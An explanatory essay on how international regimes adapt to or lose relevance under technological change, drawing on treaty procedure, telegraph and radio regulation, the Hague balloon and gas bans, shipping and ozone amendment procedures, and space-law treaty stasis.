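# How international institutions lose relevance when technology outpaces their procedures

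## Relevance, procedures and the speed of technology

International institutions are the treaties, organisations and standing conferences through which states make common rules on matters that cross borders, such as radio frequencies, merchant shipping or nuclear material. Scholars of international politics call the rules, organisations and decision procedures on a subject a regime. No legislature stands above states, so a new rule generally binds only the states that have agreed to it. Dozens of governments reach agreement through procedures, which are fixed steps by which members make, change, interpret or check their rules. These steps often take years and sometimes decades, during which a technology can change several times.

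Since the telegraph, some international regimes have adapted to new technology. Their members changed the rules, methods or membership to cover it, and then put those changes to use. Other regimes atrophied. Their delegates kept meeting while governments and companies settled the important questions elsewhere or left them unsettled. These regimes lost relevance, the degree to which an institution's decisions shape what the important actors do on its subject. The problem has come up again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because governments are now building international bodies to deal with it.

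### From mandate to amendment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for making a treaty. Many of them apply only where a treaty's drafters have not chosen otherwise, so the details vary, but the order of the steps is much the same everywhere. The High Seas Treaty, a 2023 agreement on protecting marine life in the parts of the ocean that belong to no country, is a recent example of the process.

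Delegates need a mandate before they can negotiate a treaty, and getting one can take years. According to the United Nations' chronology, a consultative meeting discussed marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction in June 2004. A working group then held nine sessions between 2006 and 2015, a preparatory committee held four more in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the General Assembly convened a conference to write the text. Deciding whether to negotiate, and about what, took thirteen and a half years. In bodies that work by consensus, where a proposal fails if any member formally objects, a single government can keep a subject at this stage indefinitely by asking for further study.

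Negotiating the High Seas Treaty took five substantive sessions over about five years, and the conference adopted the text on 19 June 2023. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a treaty. Adoption does not yet bind any state. The Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting, but an international conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, or choose a different rule by the same majority. The High Seas conference used consensus. This has an advantage, since governments that have lost a vote may be slow to ratify, but it also lets one determined objector force the removal of a clause or block the whole draft.

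Signature comes next, but for most multilateral treaties it does not settle the matter, though news reports often treat it as if it did. A government that signs "subject to ratification" takes on only a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and even that lapses once it makes clear that it will not join. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying, which takes effect when it deposits a signed document with the treaty's keeper, often the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that the interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. But there is generally no time limit, so a state can sign and then do nothing for decades. It cannot stop the others by staying out, but it remains free of the obligations, and if it is home to the leading companies or the largest arsenal, its absence may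 matter more than the membership of fifty other states.

When a treaty enters into force, it begins to bind the states that have ratified it. If the drafters set no condition, every negotiating state must consent first, which gives each one a veto. Most drafters therefore require a set number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by particular states, each of which then has a veto. The High Seas Treaty needed sixty ratifications and then a wait of 120 days. The sixtieth came on 19 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Marine Biodiversity Treaty to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025), and Secretary-General António Guterres praised the "rapid pace". When the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, so at least 62 governments had signed but not yet ratified it. Germany, Canada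 and Australia were among those that joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 100, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027, more than twenty-two years after that first consultative meeting.

This is not especially slow for a treaty, since the convention on the law of treaties itself took longer. The UN's International Law Commission put the topic on its agenda in 1949, a conference in Vienna adopted the convention in 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

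Changing a treaty that is in force means repeating much of the process that created it, because an amendment is a new agreement. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, every party may take part in negotiating an amendment, but it binds only the parties that accept it. A state that declines stays under the old text, so two versions of a treaty can be in force at once, with different obligations between different pairs of members. One reluctant state therefore cannot necessarily block an amendment, but it can make the amendment useless if its conduct is what the amendment was meant to govern.

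Treaty drafters have built in shortcuts. They can put the details in a technical annex, which members can change more easily than the treaty itself. They can also provide for tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. The parties can also agree on how to interpret the existing words, and the Vienna Convention gives weight to such agreements and to settled practice. Some regimes rely so heavily on these less formal means that they stop amending their treaties altogether, a condition the lawyer Brian Israel calls treaty stasis. A state cannot easily withdraw from a treaty on the ground that technology has changed. An unforeseen change of circumstances releases it only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the obligations it has still to perform.

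### Survival and relevance

About two in five of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 have disappeared, but many others have kept their offices, budgets and annual meetings long after they stopped achieving much. Lists of organisations do not show this. Gray (2020), in *Life, Death, Inertia, Change*, argued that whether an organisation exists is a poor guide to how well it is doing, and had already tried to measure the difference between the two.

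In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, classified seventy economic organisations year by year from 1948 to 2013. All had secretariats and aimed at least at free trade among their members. Gray judged activity by whether the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard reference work, listed the organisation as active or recorded meetings in that year. Gray measured output by subtracting the trade a "gravity model" predicted among an organisation's members from their actual trade. The model predicts how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common border, language or colonial past. An organisation counted as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if it met but its members traded less. It counted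 as dead in any year when the *Yearbook* did not list it or listed it as inactive, whatever its members' trade.

About 52% of the sample was coded as alive and functioning, nearly 38% as zombies and around 10% as dead. The coding is annual, so organisations can move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade bloc, was a zombie from 1994 but alive again by 2013, after its members held their first full meeting in eighteen years. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and they were based in cities where good staff would want to live.

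Gray concedes that the measure behind the 38% may look blunt, but reports that it agrees well with three other scholarly ratings of regional organisations. Trade is a reasonable yardstick for a trade bloc but cannot be used to judge an arms control treaty. The measure also misses organisations that take on new roles, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade liberalisation but became a serious peacekeeper from 1990. And because a gravity model describes average trade, some groups of countries will always fall below its predictions, however well their organisations perform. The safest reading is that a large minority of economic organisations keep meeting without visible results, and that the exact share depends on the yardstick.

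"Zombie" also suggests that nothing can be done. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a policy brief published that August, replaces the three categories with four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own recent past, because a body that has always met every four years is not failing just because it did not meet last year.

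| | Meetings falling | Meetings stable | Meetings rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities rising | Change | Change | Life (growth) |
| Activities stable | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| Activities falling | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |

Some cells are deliberately ambiguous. More meetings without results may be empty routine or the negotiation that comes before a reform, and it takes several years of observation to tell which. Gray's main warning is that stagnation need not mean failure. A quiet organisation keeps its legal authority, its records and its habit of bringing people together, at fairly low cost. The brief's best example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan. It lost its purpose when the money wound down in the 1950s, and its attempt to negotiate a European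 free trade area failed. But its members went on meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with a new mission in economic policy, statistics and country reviews.

The brief also separates two causes of poor output. Sometimes member governments do not want to authorise anything, and more staff will not change that. At other times they do, but the secretariat lacks the people or skills to deliver, and a declaration by ministers will not supply them.

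None of these measures quite captures relevance, and Gray does not present them as doing so, writing in the brief that a vitality state does not show whether an organisation performs well. The Caribbean Community, for example, regularly produces plans and communiqués that its members have repeatedly failed to carry out. Judging an institution's relevance requires looking at what the states and companies with the most influence over the subject do, and asking whether they would have done the same without the institution.

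### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. The gap depends on how drafters write the rules as well as on how fast the rules and the technology change. A speed limit written for petrol cars also works for electric ones because it regulates speed rather than the type of engine. If the rule had limited the number of cylinders instead, electric cars would have needed a new one.

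In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why starting sooner is not enough. While a technology is young, governments can still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say where to steer it. By the time the effects are clear, companies, armies and ordinary users have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, applies to domestic regulators as much as to diplomats.

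Treaties can suffer from both halves of the Collingridge dilemma at once. Delegates have to fix the wording at adoption, when they may know little about the technology, and the wording starts to bind only after ratification, when the technology may be well entrenched. The High Seas Treaty entered into force in 2026 with the text adopted in June 2023. A delay like that does little harm in marine conservation but could do a good deal in software. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For an international regime, that depends mostly on amendment procedures and the shortcuts around them.

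How quickly an institution responds to a technology also depends on what its members want. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it was in force before the end of October. The same kind of procedure had taken three decades for the law of treaties, but this time governments wanted a result, and a narrow one. When a regime falls behind a technology, the cause may be that its procedures are too slow or that some members are content with the delay.

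### Four ways technology can hurt an institution

The simplest kind of damage occurs when a rule no longer covers the technology in use. Suppose a group of coastal states bans fishing nets longer than two kilometres. A few years later, fleets start using underwater loudspeakers to herd fish into short nets. Every captain obeys the treaty, but the stocks still collapse. If the treaty's wording allows it, members may be able to fix this by agreeing on a broader interpretation. Otherwise, they need an amendment.

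In other cases the rule still covers the new technology, but inspectors can no longer check compliance. For example, five countries that share a river might agree to cap the water each takes from it, and inspectors might enforce the cap by counting the pumps along the banks. Then cheap drilling equipment lets farmers draw the same water through tunnels that start inside their barns. The cap still applies to every litre, so redrafting it would not help. The countries need a new way to measure the water taken, and permission to use it on each other's land. Until they have both, each government will suspect the others of cheating, and may start to cheat for that reason.

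A regime can also have a sound rule and good inspectors but be unable to change the rule in time. Suppose a treaty lists forty banned pesticides. Members can add to the list only at a conference held every four years, and each addition then needs ratification. Chemists can bring a slightly different compound to market every six months. By the time a new entry takes effect, growers have switched to another compound, and the list covers only pesticides that nobody uses any more. The fault lies in the amendment procedure, and members may have to follow that same procedure to change it.

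Finally, the actors who matter may take an issue out of one institution and settle it in another, or outside all of them, which diplomats and scholars call forum shifting. In a hypothetical case, an organisation with 150 member states sets safety standards for parcel drones, and three companies come to fly nearly all of the world's parcels. The companies agree on a collision-avoidance system among themselves, and the two governments that license them endorse it in a joint statement. The organisation finishes its own standard the following year, on schedule and with a unanimous vote, but no manufacturer builds to it. A count of the organisation's meetings and documents would not show this loss of relevance.

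## Telegraph, radio, balloons and gas, 1865 to 1925

Telegraph lines crossed European borders before governments had common rules for them. Between 1849 and 1865 the states of western Europe made various bilateral and regional agreements on equipment, codes and charges. France then invited the European states to Paris to replace these with one treaty, and twenty of them signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May 1865, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), as the organisation founded by the convention is now called. In 1899 many of the same governments met at The Hague and agreed to ban some new weapons. The telegraph rules lasted and grew, but the Hague rules on aerial bombing and poison gas had collapsed by the middle of the First World War.

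### How the telegraph union took in the telephone

The signatories of 1865 expected the technology to change, so they put equipment, operating procedures and accounts into regulations annexed to the convention and agreed to hold periodic conferences to revise the rules. But the early conventions still contained so much detail that delegates kept having to reopen the treaty itself. At a conference in Rome, they asked the union's bureau to move everything that needed regular revision into the regulations and leave only the permanent provisions in the convention, according to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*. The convention they adopted at St Petersburg in 1875 had 21 articles, down from 65 in the Rome version. Governments did not revise it again until 1932, as the ITU notes, so for 57 years they kept up with the technology entirely through the regulations.

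The 1875 telegraph convention left the choice of equipment to its regulations. Both are reprinted in the ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Saint-Pétersbourg*. In the convention, governments promised to run their international wires under the best conditions that experience had revealed, without naming any machine. The regulations named the Morse and Hughes instruments, and kept them in use only until members agreed to introduce others. Telegraph officials revised the regulations at eight conferences between 1875 and 1932. A revision officially needed every government's approval, but according to the ITU's centenary history, *From Semaphore to Satellite* (1965), conferences in practice decided by simple majority, and a government that disliked the result could formally refuse to be bound, though few did. Private cable companies could join the discussion but not vote.

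Alexander Graham Bell spoke the first sentence over a telephone in 1876, and the union officially recognised the invention at its Berlin conference in 1885. Its members then had nearly 69,000 telephone subscribers but only 304 kilometres of line between cities, so there was almost no international service to regulate. Most delegates thought rules were premature, and they added just five paragraphs to the telegraph regulations, including a five-minute unit for charging calls and a ten-minute limit if other people were waiting, according to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Berlin, 1885)*. By 1903 traffic had grown enough for delegates to write fifteen articles with more than sixty paragraphs, according to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (London, 1903)*, and they did not have to amend the convention to do so.

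The telephone was a fairly gentle test for the union. In much of Europe the same state administrations ran both the telegraph and the telephone, and some of them were glad that the telephone grew slowly. The British government had spent over £10 million buying out private telegraph companies, and in 1880 it won a court ruling that a telephone was legally a telegraph. The rules also remained European. The separate telephone regulations that the union adopted in 1932 did not cover transatlantic calls, which had begun five years earlier.

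### Marconi and the duty to answer

Radio was harder, because a private company made money by keeping it closed. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor working in London, founded a company in 1897 that at first only sold equipment. It then built shore stations along the main sea routes, put its own operators on ships that carried its sets, and forbade them to exchange messages with ships using any other make. Every ship that signed up made the rival systems less useful. In 1902 a shore station refused a courtesy message from Prince Heinrich of Prussia to President Theodore Roosevelt because the prince's ship carried another make of radio.

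Germany called nine countries to Berlin the following year. George Codding's *The International Telecommunication Union* (1952) recounts that the head of the German delegation told them that only ending monopoly and setting rules against interference could prevent a war of all against all. Germany also had an industry to protect. Its radio makers merged that same year into Telefunken, Marconi's main competitor. Seven of the nine signed a protocol under which coast stations would accept telegrams from ships whatever equipment the ships used. Britain and Italy, which both had contracts with Marconi, refused.

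The full conference met in Berlin in 1906 and wrote a separate radio convention, modelled on the telegraph one, with its own annexed regulations. The American ambassador described the bargaining in a dispatch to Washington (Tower 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The central provision, Article 3, required coast stations and ships to exchange messages "without distinction of the radio-telegraphic system". To keep Britain in, delegates let a government exempt some of its coast stations as long as it opened others to serve the same area. Eighteen countries declared at once that they would never use the exemption. The Americans also wanted to require ships to answer one another, and the chief British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail". The conference moved that obligation into a supplementary agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign.

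Those compromises let ships go on ignoring one another, but they kept the leading maritime power inside the regime. The drafting also allowed for new technology. Article 3 set out what a station had to do but not how it had to be built, so it applied equally to the spark transmitters of 1906 and to the valve sets that replaced them. To prevent evasion, delegates allowed a future system that could not communicate with others only if the cause lay in the nature of the system and not in "devices adopted for the sole purpose of preventing intercommunication". The regulations did not prescribe the apparatus but required it to keep pace with technical progress.

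### What the Titanic changed

The next radio conference, which governments had planned years before, opened in London on 4 June 1912, seven weeks after the *Titanic* sank. According to the Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy*, Britain, Italy and Japan had accepted within ten days that ships must take messages from each other whatever their equipment. During the conference, the Marconi company told its operators to do so.

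The sinking of the *Titanic* probably hastened Marconi's concession by making any refusal to answer a ship indefensible in public, but the concession was already on its way. Marconi had begun to settle its dispute with Telefunken, forming a joint company for German ship radio in 1911. Marconi's refusals had not caused the loss of life, since the *Carpathia*, which picked up the survivors, and the *Californian*, which was much closer and did nothing, both carried Marconi operators. The *Californian*'s only operator had tried to warn the *Titanic* of ice, been told to shut up, and gone to bed after sixteen hours on duty. The sinking had a clearer effect on the rules about listening. Ships with limited radio hours now had to listen for distress calls during the first ten minutes of every hour, and coast stations had to fall silent for three minutes in every quarter of an hour. Delegates would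 not require all ships to carry a radio, which they regarded as a matter for each country.

Fifteen years then passed without a conference, because the war prevented meetings and governments were slow to resume them. Time's *International Radio* noted in 1927 that the rules in force dated from a time when radio could send only dots and dashes. Since then broadcasting had begun, aircraft had started to carry radios, and amateurs had opened up the short-wave bands. Eighty countries met in Washington that year to consider almost 2,000 proposals. They drew up the first general table of radio frequencies but could not make it compulsory. They also phased out most spark transmitters, over the protests of shipowners. Nobody had invited the Soviet Union, so it had no duty to follow the table. By 1932 the broadcasters' union counted 32 European stations on frequencies outside the bands set aside for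 them.

In Madrid in 1932 the telegraph and radio conferences merged their treaties and created the International Telecommunication Union. The new convention defined telecommunication as signalling by wire, wireless "or other systems or processes of electric signaling", according to the ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Madrid, 1932)*. Telegraph, telephone and radio each had separate regulations under it. Until 1938 delegates had mostly legalised frequencies already in use. That year in Cairo they acted ahead of the technology for the first time, reserving channels for transatlantic air services that did not yet exist.

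### The ban on bombing from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, held at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, delegates from 26 states agreed to prohibit, for five years, dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (*Declaration (IV,1)*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross). An American officer, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the time limit, arguing that balloons were then too inaccurate to be anything but indiscriminate, but that better aircraft might one day strike precisely and shorten wars. Like many Hague rules, the ban applied only in a war between its parties, and it stopped applying to everyone in that war as soon as a non-party joined either side.

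The ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. By the second Hague conference in 1907, the Wright brothers had flown and Count Zeppelin had built airships that could be steered. Delegates renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, which they expected within about eight years. Britain signed and ratified in November 1909, according to the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), and the United States also ratified. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. The third conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force for the states that accepted it.

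The 1907 Hague declaration against bombing from balloons had no effect on the First World War. Britain was not bound by it in a war with Germany, which was not a party. A Zeppelin bombed Liège in the first days of the fighting, British naval pilots attacked airship sheds in Germany that autumn, and German raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain. The ban failed even though its wording, which included "other new methods of a similar nature", plainly covered airships and aeroplanes. The powers that could expect to gain from bombing had accepted the ban while it did not constrain them, and they abandoned it when it began to do so.

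The 1907 conference's regulations on land war, which did bind Germany, France and Britain, forbade attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. Delegates had added those three words with aircraft in mind. The rule was little more effective, because belligerents argued that a town with troops, guns or railway yards was defended.

### Gas, from projectiles to cylinders

In 1899 the conference also adopted a ban on gas, and this one had no expiry date. The parties agreed to give up projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The word "sole" was meant to exempt ordinary high-explosive shells, which also give off poisonous fumes. The United States did not join. Its delegate, the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that such shells did not exist yet and that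 gas was no crueller than drowning the crew of a torpedoed ship. Britain joined in August 1907, and its note of accession, printed in the UK Treaty Series, quoted the undertaking without the word "sole". When war broke out in 1914, the declaration bound all the main European belligerents.

German chemists first worked around the Hague declaration's ban on projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas by designing shells with a second function. In October 1914 the army fired shells that combined an irritant powder with shrapnel balls, and in January 1915 it used shells that held both tear gas and a substantial explosive charge. Neither type had much effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 steel cylinders dug into their trenches and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over French and Algerian positions. The line broke across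 several kilometres. Defenders of the attack argued that the declaration did not cover cylinders because they were not projectiles, and that the French had already used tear gas munitions.

The argument about cylinders was correct as a reading of the declaration alone, but Article 23(a) of the Hague regulations on land war, which Germany had also ratified, forbade poison and poisoned weapons outright. According to a Red Cross commentary reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the gas declaration merely applied that older customary rule to one particular weapon. On this view, the specific ban did some harm because it gave lawyers a narrow text to argue about when a broad one already covered the case.

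The 1906 radio conference had used nearly the same phrase to better effect. It used "sole purpose" to limit an exception, which left the general duty to answer other stations in place. The gas declaration used "sole object" to limit the prohibition itself, so anything outside the phrase was permitted.

After the war, delegates at a League of Nations conference in Geneva corrected the wording. The Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", a formula taken almost word for word from the Treaty of Versailles. The new wording drops the earlier references to projectiles and their sole object, and it covers mustard agent, an oily liquid that had caused more injuries than any other gas of the war. The parties also extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare", which no army had yet developed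 on any scale. The Protocol prohibited only use, and later chemical and biological treaties dealt with possession. Many states ratified it with a reservation that it would not bind them towards an enemy that used gas first.

### Wording and military advantage

A rule that names a device can be avoided by changing the device. The histories of radio and gas seem to support this. The duty to exchange radio messages lasted through several generations of transmitter, while the ban on one kind of gas shell failed within nine months of its first serious test.

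Much of the evidence suggests that the wording of the 1899 gas declaration hardly mattered, because armies use what helps them win. Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos five months after Germany had done so at Ypres. From 1916 both sides fired large numbers of shells filled with phosgene and similar gases, carrying little more explosive than they needed to burst open. The declaration had prohibited exactly such shells, but the belligerents called them reprisals and kept firing them. Germany had used cylinders at Ypres partly because it was short of shells and Fritz Haber, the chemist in charge, needed a denser cloud than artillery could then produce. The balloon ban and the article on poison were broadly worded, yet neither restrained anyone for long.

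The telegraph union's success also owed much to its members' own interests. A telegraph office with an incompatible machine lost business, so most members had good reason to follow the rules even when nobody enforced them. Marconi's company was an exception. It profited from refusing to cooperate, and it took nine years of conferences and a shipwreck to end the practice. Armies had less reason to follow rules on weapons, because an unexpected weapon could help them gain ground.

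Loose wording made the gas war easier to start, though it did not cause it. It let a government bound by a ban begin using gas while maintaining that it had kept its word. The Geneva Protocol took that option away. Italy ratified it in 1928 and sprayed mustard agent from aircraft over Ethiopia, which was also a party, in 1935 and 1936. Mussolini's government could not plausibly claim that the text did not apply. It denied the reports and later claimed the attacks were reprisals. The League had already imposed limited sanctions over the invasion and added no penalty for the gas. In the Second World War the armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Historians generally attribute this restraint more to fear of retaliation and poor preparation than to the Protocol.

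## Ships, ozone and outer space: changing treaty rules, 1944 to 2026

On paper, each revision of the telegraph union's regulations needed every government's approval. Treaty drafters in a few fields later dropped that requirement, starting with aviation in 1944, followed by merchant shipping in 1974 and the ozone treaty in 1987. Some chose tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent, and others let a large majority bind everyone. The space treaties of the 1960s and 1970s contain neither procedure, and governments have never amended them.

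### Aviation and merchant shipping

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed in Chicago in December 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its Council, a smaller body elected by the members, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote and attaches them to the convention as annexes. A standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. A government may depart from a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its practice differs so that foreign pilots know what to expect. Governments may not opt out of the rules of the air over the high seas.

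This system let ICAO write rules for jets, radar and satellite navigation without amending the Chicago Convention. Its weak point is that many governments depart from standards without giving notice, so since 1999 ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight to find out what they do in practice.

Shipping followed thirty years later. Governments had drawn up the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic*, and replaced it with new treaties in 1929, 1948 and 1960. Members of the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), meant to keep the 1960 version up to date with amendments. They adopted several sets between 1966 and 1973, the first on fire safety, after the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* burned and 90 people died. None of these amendments entered into force.

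Fifteen acceptances had been enough to bring the 1960 convention into force, provided that seven came from countries with large fleets. An amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of all the parties, which meant forty once sixty states had joined, and the number rose as membership grew. Few governments seem to have opposed the changes, but accepting an amendment took work by ministries and sometimes a vote in parliament, and doing nothing had the same effect as refusing.

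The 1974 convention took in the stalled amendments and made acceptance the default for technical changes. A proposed change goes to all members at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The parties present then adopt it by a two-thirds majority and set a deadline for objections, normally two years away but possibly as little as one. When the deadline passes, the change counts as accepted unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or their fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It enters into force six months later for everyone except the objectors, so a change takes at least eighteen months to enter into force after adoption. Changes to the articles of the convention, and to the chapter on surveys and certificates, still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

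The rule on ship transponders went through this procedure twice. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to nearby vessels and shore stations. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted a requirement to carry it on 5 December 2000 and gave governments until 1 January 2002 to object. Too few objected to block the rule, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002. It covered new ships at once but gave the smallest existing ships on international voyages until July 2007. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and others wanted this information about ships approaching their coasts much sooner. On 12 December 2002 a conference of the SOLAS parties moved the final deadline up to the end of 2004. That change entered into force on 1 July 2004, when governments under the 1960 rules would probably still have been collecting acceptances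 for the first version.

IMO members put the same procedure into their pollution treaty, MARPOL, with a minimum wait of sixteen months. It has been the IMO's normal way to amend both treaties for fifty years, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by BIMCO, an international association of shipowners. BIMCO stresses that the procedure also benefits the industry because owners know when a rule will apply and can order ships accordingly, whereas under explicit acceptance nobody knows the date until the last few governments sign.

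Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after adoption. Members still have to agree on a text and adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

### Tightening the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited eight industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used mainly in refrigeration, foams and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its drafters knew the limits were provisional. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole only two years earlier and had not settled its cause, and nobody knew how fast industry would find substitutes. The drafters required the parties to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and gave them two procedures for acting on the results.

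An "adjustment" changes the limits or the timetable for a chemical already on the list. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The original text instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals, but governments changed this in 1990 as more developing countries joined. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties and binds all of them, even those that voted against it, whereas the shipping rules let an objector stay out. The parties have so far settled their adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows it could lose a vote.

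Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A state that has not ratified the amendment is also not bound by later adjustments to the controls on the chemicals it added.

The parties used both procedures at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. They used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to the start of 1996, and the end of halon production to the start of 1994. The adjustment took effect on 22 September 1993. They also adopted an amendment adding hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder substitute for CFCs, the pesticide methyl bromide and another group of chemicals. The amendment entered into force on 14 June 1994, but only for the states that had ratified it by then. China and India did not join it until 2003.

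Governments could accept such early deadlines partly because engineers had told them the deadlines were feasible. The protocol requires the parties to convene expert panels before each review. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer and another covers the effects of its loss. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on what industry can replace, at what cost and how soon, through committees for particular uses such as refrigeration or fire protection. Many of its members have come from the companies and agencies that used the chemicals. For halons, the specialists concluded that users could recover and recycle the gas already in extinguishing systems and keep it for the few uses with no substitute. Production could stop so soon because of this. The panels report on options and leave the decision to the parties.

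Relying on industry experts can let a company use its seat to protect a product. But some members worked for firms that had found substitutes and stood to gain from an earlier ban, and engineers from different companies could check each other's claims. A diplomat from a small country who heard that a substitute would not work could ask someone who had tried it.

The Kigali Amendment shows that the protocol changes much more slowly when the subject is new. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs into the protocol in 2009. Several large developing countries and Gulf states resisted for years, arguing among other things that greenhouse gases belonged in the climate treaties. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali,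 Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019 after the required twenty ratifications. The United States, which had campaigned for it, ratified only in October 2022. Congress had already ordered a similar cut in HFCs by then, so the delay mattered less than it might seem.

The split between the two procedures is sensible. A majority can overrule parties on how quickly to control a chemical they have already agreed to control, but it cannot extend controls to a country's other industries without its government's consent.

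### Outer space

Governments wrote four of the five UN space treaties in about eight years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets out the basic rules: no state may claim territory in space, each state is responsible for its companies' activities there as well as its own, and nobody may put nuclear weapons in orbit. Three more treaties, concluded between 1968 and 1975, cover the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage and the registration of spacecraft. The fifth, the Moon Agreement of 1979, had only thirteen parties by 2014, none of them among the most active space powers. Since 1979, the UN committee that drafted all five has produced only non-binding principles and guidelines.

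Critics have taken this as evidence that space law has stalled. Brian Israel, then a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, disagreed in *Treaty Stasis* (2014). He argued that a treaty that works well becomes harder to amend as it ages, and that a long gap between treaties may be a sign that the existing ones are working.

Israel expects treaty stasis when two conditions hold. First, reopening the treaty must threaten something valuable. Successful treaties gather members and become the basis for hundreds of other agreements and national laws. Even a small technical amendment invites governments to renegotiate everything else, and it splits the common rules if some of them stay out. Second, the treaty must leave room to deal with new activities by other means, such as bilateral agreements, joint declarations or an agreed reading of its general principles.

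His main example is remote sensing, or observing the Earth by satellite. In the 1970s many governments disliked foreign satellites photographing their territory. The UN General Assembly settled the matter in 1986 by unanimously adopting a set of principles. A treaty would have taken many years to ratify, while the resolution gave everyone a common understanding as the technology was coming into use. Space agencies later built on it by agreeing to share satellite images after natural disasters, and relief organisations have used this agreement hundreds of times.

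Israel also considered debris removal, in which one spacecraft captures a dead satellite or a fragment and drags it out of the way. Under the treaties, a space object still belongs to whoever launched it, so nobody may remove another country's debris without permission. Some delegates wanted a new treaty on removal. Israel replied that the removing country and the owner can sign a contract that covers consent and divides liability, while the existing rules protect any third country that suffers damage. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty would need acceptance by a majority of its parties, which was 52 at the time, and could leave states with different rules on ownership in orbit.

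Israel did not claim that stasis is always healthy. Treaties with annexes or tacit acceptance, such as SOLAS and MARPOL, can avoid it because their members can update the details without endangering the rest. Nor should stasis occur where governments want something the treaty's principles do not allow. Israel also raised the possibility that powerful states are comfortable with stasis because they can impose their own reading of an old text. He answered that the states that use space most have the most to lose from unsettling the rules. That is probably true, but those are largely the same powerful states, and Israel worked for one of them.

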